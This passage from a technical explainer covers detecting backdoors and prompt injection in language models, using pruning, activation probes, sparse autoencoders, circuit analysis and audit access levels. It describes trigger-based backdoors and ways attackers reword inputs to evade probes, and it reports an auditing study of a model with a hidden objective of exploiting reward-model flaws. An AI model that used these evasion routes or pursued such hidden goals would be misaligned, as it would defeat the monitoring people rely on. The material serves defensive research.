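For backdoors that make the model's tone negative, deleting half the attention heads or layers lowered the backdoor's success rate from 46% to 26%, while the model's exam score fell from 58% to 44%. Deleting 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, even though the model was now guessing on the exam. The researchers interpret this as the backdoor surviving, but the judge model may have rated some of the broken text as negative. Either way, pruning did not give the owner a usable model.

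More selective methods may do better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* proposes removing only the neurons that matter most to the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) is based on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and uses it to remove the unknown one. This would be especially useful to an owner who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger. But that owner couldn't directly check that the removal had worked, because that requires running the model with the trigger.

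## Reading a model's activations while it runs

A backdoor missed before deployment still has to change what the model computes when its trigger arrives. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can read the activations during each run and raise an alarm before the model answers. The same approach can catch prompt injections and requests for help with an attack, neither of which requires tampering with the weights.

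### A linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold τ:

w · h > τ,

where h is the list of activations and w the list of multipliers. Training a probe changes only w and τ, and leaves the model's weights alone.

The simplest way to choose w starts from two sets of examples, one with the property of interest and one without. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two sets. A natural rule is to put a new input in the set whose average is nearer, so h has the property if

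‖h − μ₁‖² < ‖h − μ₀‖².

Multiplying out both sides, the term ‖h‖² cancels and leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀) · h > (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²) / 2.

This is a linear probe with w = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of the means. The threshold on the right is the score of the point halfway between the two means.

Suppose the gateway uses a language model to read attachments, and one of the model's layers has only two activations. The developer records them for three harmless files and three that contain a prompt injection.

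| File | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 7 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 8 |
| Harmless | (3, 3) | 15 |
| Injection | (4, 3) | 18 |
| Injection | (5, 5) | 25 |
| Injection | (6, 4) | 26 |

The averages are (2, 2) and (5, 4), so w is (3, 2) and the score is 3h₁ + 2h₂. The threshold is (41 − 8)/2 = 16.5, which separates all six files.

A new injection with activations (4, 2) scores 16, so the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold to 15.5 would catch it, but a harmless file with activations (3, 3.4) scores 15.8 and would then cause a false alarm. Setting the threshold at the halfway point makes sense if missed injections and false alarms are equally bad. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a developer might instead set the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless files exceed. Finding that score requires no examples of attacks.

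Many probes replace the difference of means with logistic regression, which adjusts w and the threshold together to fit the labels and converts the score into a probability.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the clean and poisoned versions of the toy gateway network both store the suspicion score s and the author name t as activations. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads the author name perfectly in both, although the clean version ignores it. To tell the versions apart, an analyst has to raise t and watch the output, which falls only in the poisoned version.

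In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information in activations, such as sentence length and grammatical categories. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding such information.

For example, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that linear probes could detect whether a model had just read a prompt injection, even in two base models that had not yet been trained in how to behave. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, report from the same work that in 47% of 634 cases where the probe correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still failed to act defensively.

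### Probes for known triggers

Reese and colleagues tested difference-of-means probes on the first 40 of 209 language models that TrojAI's test group had trained. Each backdoor made a model produce a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger. They inserted the trigger at a random point in a question, cut off the rest of the text, and recorded the activations at the last token. They counted the backdoor as active only if the phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. They then trained a separate probe for each layer and each backdoor.

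A probe could do well on this test just by recognising the trigger's last word. To control for this, the researchers ran a second version in which the clean texts ended with a false trigger made up of only that word. Before the first layer, the probes then did no better than guessing. They had done well there without the false triggers, so the control was necessary.

The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random triggered text scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, with or without false triggers. Picking the best layer by its test result overstates the probes' performance, but probably not by much, because performance levelled off after the fourth layer in almost every case.

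Detection depended strongly on where the planted phrase had appeared in training. The mean was 0.998 when the phrase always came straight after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when it could come anywhere later, perhaps because in that case the model doesn't have to start preparing the phrase as soon as it reads the trigger.

All of these probes were trained on examples that contained the trigger, so the results don't show that a probe can find an unknown backdoor. For a known trigger, a probe might catch variations that simply blocking the trigger would miss, but the experiment didn't test this.

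### Detecting prompt injection

Probes are better suited to detecting prompt injection, because a developer can collect many examples without knowing the exact words of the next attack. *DriftNet* (2026) lists several such detectors. One, TaskTracker, compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. The probes that detect exposure to injections reached a ROC-AUC above 0.90 on eight models. All of these methods need the model's activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use them unless the provider runs them.

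A probe's high score may still come from something other than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes for agents, which are language models that call tools such as email and web search. In the usual test, the probe must distinguish moments just after the agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. These moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier given only seven numbers for position and length, and nothing from the model, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

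Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two controls. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes whose harmless examples included clean twins, look-alikes, and other moments from clean conversations. For each kind of text, the table shows the percentage that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as a median over six models.

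| Text | Usual training, familiar applications | New training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Instructions to people | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The new training removed most false alarms, but in unfamiliar applications the probes also missed many more plain-text attacks. The two sets of probes used slightly different training methods, but most of the improvement came from the data. When Kale and Vishwanath applied the newer method to the usual data, the resulting probes still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

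With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of a new application's normal traffic, the new probes did worse than the usual ones, catching 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent compared with 87%. A simple classifier that read only the text also caught 87%. But when the researchers kept the threshold from the training applications, the text classifier caught only 38%, while the new probes caught 82%. So probes have some advantage over reading the text, but it depends on how the developer sets the threshold.

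Other researchers have found similar problems. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) added controls because its probe's near-perfect score might have come from detecting an overlay on the screen rather than malicious content. As its control, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a detector on several datasets and tested it on one left out of training. This exposed a gap of about 8 percentage points compared with testing within a single dataset.

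These controls can rule out only the cues that someone thought to test. Kale and Vishwanath note, for example, that their benchmark reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe could partly rely on the account's name.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Even a detector that responds to the injection itself may not show whether the model will obey it. Gupta and Tembey adapted five detection methods to the same prompts and compared them on two models, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each. They calculated ROC-AUC separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks that failed.

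| What the method measures | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection, at the last token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concepts the model may be about to express | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure to an injection in a tool's output | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Outside text represented like a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
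| Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The first method was best at detecting failed attacks, which are the less urgent ones. On Qwen it was poor at detecting successful attacks. The attention method had the opposite pattern, probably because a model has to draw on the attacker's text in order to follow it. A company that wants to stop harm should therefore test a detector on attacks that worked. (The ranking may not hold for the original versions of these methods, because Gupta and Tembey changed some of them to fit their test.)

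### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Companies already use probes in products. Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Two papers from January 2026 give much more detail about probes that detect harmful requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for screening for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token using activations from all the model's layers. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the system averages the scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average in deployment.

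The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The full system needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier one that used a language model on every conversation.

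Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The earlier system had two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. These are too few weaknesses to show that the new system is more secure, but they suggest that the savings didn't make it much weaker.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

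Averaging scores over all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 average of a harmless prompt.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already tried other ways to combine scores, such as taking the highest score or the highest average over a short window. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe uses windows of ten tokens and gives some tokens more weight than others. The table compares this probe with three alternatives, with all figures in percentages.

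| Method | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 47.56 |
| Probe using highest scores | 1.88 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.94 |
| Preferred probe, short windows | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
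| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 20.65 |

Using the highest scores catches every long attack, but a long harmless prompt also gives the probe many chances to flag it by mistake. The short windows largely solve this problem. They don't help much when a language model rewrites the attack as a story. The preferred probe misses 42% of these rewritten attacks and 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation.

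The choice of threshold reflects the company's priorities. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. These weights make sense for a product whose users are mostly harmless, but a company protecting something more dangerous might choose different ones.

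The preferred probe had a similar overall error to the language-model judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error further, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

### GAVEL: rules built from small detectors

A probe's alarm doesn't show why it was raised. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by detecting smaller pieces of behaviour and combining them in readable rules. The paper compares these with the rules of Snort, which looks for attacks in network traffic, and YARA, which looks for patterns in files. Security teams share such rules and can adapt them without retraining anything. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reported on the method's presentation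 at Black Hat USA 2026, a large security conference.

Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. For each element, they took several hundred short texts and told the model to think about the element while revising each text. They recorded the outputs of the attention layers and trained one small neural network to recognise all the elements. A rule then combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for phishing, for example, is:

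create content AND (tell someone to click OR ask someone to provide something OR personal information)

If all the elements in a rule appear during the conversation, the system can stop the model and show which tokens set off the rule. A company could change the rule without training a new detector, as long as the elements the new rule needs already exist.

GAVEL, tested with nine rules on a model with 7 billion weights, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about related subjects. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had an average false-alarm rate of 7%, and 35% for phishing. Adding harmless chatter to the conversations reduced a GPT-4 judge's detection rate to 12% in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GAVEL slowed the model by less than 1%.

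These results may be too optimistic for real traffic. GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training texts and the test conversations, so the two may share a style. On UltraChat, a separate collection of ordinary conversations, the false-alarm rate was 8.8%, which would be far too high if each alarm blocked a user.

Readable rules can also be too broad. The rule against election propaganda fires when the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics, so it would also fire on a neutral guide for voters. A reviewer can see this problem in the rule and correct it, but a mistake in an element detector is as hard to see as in any other probe, because each element is still a learned pattern.

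### Probes and assertions

Ordinary programs also check themselves while they run. A programmer could protect the ten-line parser by adding this line before the loop:

```c
assert(n <= 64);
```

If n is 65, the program stops. The assertion never rejects a file whose title fits in the array, and reading the assertion doesn't help an attacker, because any title long enough to overflow the array triggers it.

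A probe only estimates, from examples, whether a condition holds. In the two-activation model, an attacker can get a harmful injection past the probe by rewording it until its score falls below 16.5. Kale and Vishwanath cite research showing that attackers can optimise inputs so that the activations look harmless, but they didn't test their own probes against such inputs. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

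Assertions are also easier to maintain than probes. The limit of 64 still applies if someone rewrites the loop, but retraining a model changes its activations, so the developer has to retest the probe and may have to retrain it.

The gateway should therefore use assertions wherever it can state the condition exactly, for example that the language model's verdict is one of the permitted labels. Nobody can write an assertion that detects whether an attachment contains text meant to instruct the model. A probe can estimate this with little enough computation to run on every file, and the gateway can send the files the probe flags to a slower check.

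## Tracing features and circuits inside a model

When a probe flags an attachment, the gateway's owner learns that the activations resemble those of earlier attacks, but not which parts of the model produced them or whether those parts affect the verdict. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by working out what the parts of a network compute and how they interact. Assessors hope this would let them find the part that implements a backdoor and recognise what it does, even if nobody knows the trigger.

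### Features

A feature is a direction in activation space, or a single neuron, that stands for one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts whether the concept is present and changing it changes the model's behaviour to match. A "French" feature, for example, should be active on French text, and adding it to the activations should push the model towards writing French.

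Features are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. In one image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite an experiment in which neurons mixed concepts even though the network had enough neurons to keep them apart.

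### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, an analyst needs a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h by adding up one direction d per feature:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

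‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which costs 7λ. It can also use 5 times the third direction alone, which costs only 5λ. The penalty therefore favours the explanation with a single feature. (Every direction has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny feature values and very long directions.)

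The penalty also makes a feature's value always too low. With the third direction alone, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2 instead of z = 5. Newer designs reduce this problem. Another problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. An assessor who monitors a feature for French might miss French recipes if those have a separate feature.

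An autoencoder's features also come without names. To name one, an analyst or another language model collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This method has a serious weakness when the target is a backdoor, because if none of the texts searched contains the trigger, the feature that responds to it will either never fire or be named after something else.

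### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. One well-known circuit uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. The first head has recorded, at the word "Potter", that the previous word was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the second head finds this record and copies "Potter" as the likely next word.

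Researchers test such explanations by changing the model's activations and watching the output. Ablation switches a part off, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

An analyst can try both on the toy gateway network, with its suspicion score s and author-name input t. In this example, the poisoned network has three hidden neurons, n₁ = s, n₂ = t and n₃ = t, and outputs the score ReLU(n₁ − n₂), so it computes n₃ but doesn't use it.

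| Run on a malicious file with s = 0.9 | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the author name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| With the author name | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With the name, n₃ ablated | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With the name, n₂ ablated | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Without the name, n₂ patched from the second run | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both n₂ and n₃ detect the author name perfectly, so a probe could use either, but only n₂ affects the score. Ablating n₂ disables the backdoor, and patching its activation from a run with the author name into a run without it triggers the backdoor. The backdoor's circuit therefore runs from the author name through n₂ to the score.

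Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If the score were ReLU(n₁ − n₂ − n₄), with n₄ also equal to t, switching off either n₂ or n₄ alone would leave the score at 0. Someone testing one neuron at a time would conclude that neither is involved in the backdoor. Testing every pair would solve this, but a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs.

### Reverse engineering a binary

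This work resembles reverse engineering, in which an analyst tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program, or binary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper by Elhage and colleagues that made this comparison. The comparison is fair for the starting point, since both begin with a finished product that has no documentation. The experiments are similar too. Ablation is much like disabling one instruction in a binary to see whether the program still requires a licence key.

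But a binary gives the analyst more information about the trigger. If malware compares a file's author with a fixed name, the binary usually contains that name or an encoded version of it, and the analyst can find the comparison without running the program on a file by that author. A network's arithmetic is just as exact, but the analyst can't read the trigger directly from its weights. Analysts mostly learn what a feature responds to from inputs that activate it.

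A binary also usually started as source code, so there is a readable program to recover. Nobody wrote a readable version of a trained network, and a short one may not exist. Analysts who recover a program's source code can compile it and compare the result with the original. A sparse autoencoder nearly always rebuilds activations with some error, and part of a backdoor could be in what it leaves out.

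Explanations of networks are also narrower. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods find the circuit behind a single output token. That might be enough for a gateway model that answers "safe" or "malicious", but it is much less likely to be enough for a coding agent that writes a hundred lines.

### Looking for a backdoor's features

Two studies have tried sparse autoencoders on models with known backdoors, with very different results.

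In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned version of a small question-answering model. The poisoned version gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained 12 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the outputs of the models' feed-forward layers. Some features had clear meanings, such as quantities, the past or music.

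To look for a trojan feature, they used three sets of Wikipedia passages: some containing "playfully", some containing the harmless word "talkative", and some chosen at random. They recorded which features were active on neutral words in each set, such as a year or the name of a city. They then measured the overlap between two sets as

number of features active in both / number of features active in either.

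If the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the harmless word "talkative" did too, so Reese and colleagues could not conclude that any feature belonged to the trojan.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models with 1 and 8 billion weights and a harmless backdoor. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French. A different phrase produces German. The researchers looked for features that fired on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct (precision, P) with the share of triggers it catches (recall, R):

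F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the 8-billion-weight model, the best features reached a perfect F1 of 1.0, including features at layer 15 in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running vector that connects the layers. But ablating one attention feature with a perfect F1 had no effect on the backdoor, and adding it to prompts without the trigger produced French only 1% of the time. Like n₃ in the toy network, it was a detector that did not control the output. Features in the running vector had a much stronger effect, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

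The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model switched language after its trigger, before and after the researchers ablated selected features of the running vector. The "before" figures already include the effect of replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| Triggers in the autoencoder's training text? | Layer | Language | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
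| Yes | 15 | French | 82% | 3% |
| Yes | 15 | German | 92% | 0% |
| Yes | 31 | French | 71% | 77% |
| No | 26 | French | 75% | 39% |
| No | 26 | German | 92% | 39% |

By layer 31, the output language is already set, so the features there reflect it without controlling it. Suppressing German was also easier than inducing it. In tests of individual layers, no feature learned from text with triggers made the model write German more than 1% of the time on ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen very little German in training.

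Both groups knew the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues used it much more. Triggered examples made up about 1% of the training text for their best autoencoders. Earlier work had traced the backdoor's circuit and shown that its signal passes through the last token of the trigger, so the team knew where to look. They also scored each feature separately.

Reese and colleagues looked at other words in the passage, where a feature that fires only on "playfully" would be invisible. Their overlap measure would also have struggled to register a single feature. If the same 1,000 features are active with and without the trigger, one extra trojan feature lowers the overlap only from 1 to 1,000/1,001. They suggest using more knowledge of the trojan when training the autoencoder, which is close to what Antoun and colleagues did. (The models and backdoors also differed, so it isn't possible to say how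 much each choice mattered.)

A real assessor doesn't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without it. At layer 15, these still learned features that could switch the language, with success rates of 91% for French and 93% for German. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the triggers worked only 16% of the time for French and never for German. The autoencoders had mostly left out the backdoor's signal, so an assessor who studied only their features would have been examining a model with almost no backdoor.

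Even this test wasn't fully blind, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to calculate F1. They also couldn't reliably train autoencoders on a model with 24 billion weights. So the method is useful for investigating a known backdoor, but there is little evidence yet that it can find an unknown one.

### Neurons or learned features

Sparse autoencoders are worth using only if neurons mix concepts and the learned features are more useful than individual neurons. Both assumptions have been questioned. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

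*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons in the feed-forward layers describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He estimates that in one language model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

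On this view, many neurons that seem to mix concepts first detected one concept and later came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers older counter-evidence, though only from the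 image classifier AlexNet. It found that combinations of neurons gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than individual neurons did.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the concepts that make a neuron fire or the concepts it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both. One neuron fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can therefore have many causes and still have one clear effect, which would help an assessor work out what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

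Most of this evidence also comes from ordinary text, which is a problem for security. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model to zero, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 models. Within one family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so there were many more to examine.

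Because triggers are so rare, a simplified model could also omit a backdoor completely with almost no change in its average error. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes, and a backdoor could look much like that.

Neurons have one clear advantage for an assessor: they are part of the model itself, so there is no rebuilt version that might leave out a backdoor. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, but it requires access to the base model. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

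Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully decompose a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour.

### How a known mechanism shortens a proof

An explanation of a circuit can also shorten a formal proof. Suppose a network must find the largest of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible lists. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

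Now suppose an analyst discovers that the network gives each number n an attention weight proportional to e⁴ⁿ, averages the numbers with these weights, and rounds the result. If the largest number is m, a smaller number m − g gets at most e⁻⁴ᵍ of the total weight, so it lowers the average by at most ge⁻⁴ᵍ. This bound is largest when g = 1, where it is about 0.018. Nine other numbers can therefore lower the average by at most about 0.16. That is less than 0.5, so rounding always gives m, and the analyst can prove this without running the 10²⁰ checks.

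In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on real but very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The transformers had learned to find the largest number in a short list, roughly by attending to it and copying it. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guaranteed a minimum accuracy, and tested them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

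The main obstacle they found is that trained weights never follow a formula like e⁴ⁿ exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof has to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst-case errors add up as they do in interval analysis.

### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied a related idea to a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The task was to decide whether a text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark. Somani first tried to extract a circuit from the trained model and test it on new prompts. The first two circuits each got all 256 new prompts right, but in the final and largest test, a circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt out of 512. One error hardly matters in an explanation, but it makes a proof impossible. For a similar task with brackets,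 one circuit got 255 of 256 prompts right, and an exact one needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

Somani therefore made the model easier to verify by removing the steps that rescale the activations, which involve square roots and division. Somani also replaced an attention head with a small program that chooses positions by fixed rules, then retrained only the matrices that carry information through this head. The resulting circuit had three connections, from the input through one feed-forward layer and the program to the output. Somani proved four properties of this circuit for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

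| Property | What it means here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program | All 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice | All 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Deleting a connection changes the choice on at least one prompt | 640 such prompts for each connection |
| Robustness | Changing each of the circuit's final activations by up to 0.01 doesn't change the choice | All 1,280 prompts |

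The robustness proof uses the same rule as the certifier that Murray examined: if each activation changes by at most ε, the choice is safe whenever the right mark's lead is more than Lε. Here L is easy to calculate because, after the changes, the scores for the two marks are linear functions of the final activations. If u and v are the weights for the right and wrong marks, then

L = |u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …

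For example, if the lead is 2 and L is 100, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.02.

The simpler circuit also made checking much faster. An earlier method took about 494 seconds to build the formula for a single prompt, so all 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week. The new method checked all four properties on every prompt in 67 seconds.

Somani notes that the proofs apply to the modified model, not the original, and only to the choice between two quotation marks on the listed prompts. The solver found a counterexample outside the list. A computer could check the 1,280 choices by running the circuit, so the proofs are mainly useful for properties like robustness, which covers infinitely many small changes.

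The original model also had a backup route. With two of its important attention heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Somani froze all the other weights during retraining, which prevented it from adding another route around the program, but the existing route remains.

The proofs can also miss backdoors, because they describe the circuit with every other connection deleted. In the poisoned toy network, the circuit from n₁ to the score is provably correct on its own. With n₂ deleted, the score always equals s, so the gateway stops the attacker's file, but it still delivers the file when it uses the complete network.

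## Inspection from inside compared with testing from outside

Probes, weight comparisons and circuit analysis need access to a model's internals, which many assessors don't have. A company that rents a model over the internet can usually only send it inputs and read its outputs. To find out how much such a company misses, researchers have planted flaws in models and let other people, or AI agents, search for them.

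### Levels of access

With black-box access, an assessor can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each output token or some of the activations. With white-box access, the assessor has all the weights and activations, and can calculate gradients, switch off parts of the model or train it further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses roughly these definitions, but also counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, reasonably, since a developer can run the training for an assessor without handing over the weights.

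Papers differ on whether white-box access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes training data as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool calls without the model's weights. So when a study reports that white-box access helped, it's worth checking what the assessors had access to. Hughes and colleagues, for example, assumed access to the weights but not to the training data.

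### Anthropic's hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated it without knowing this, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to black-box access failed.

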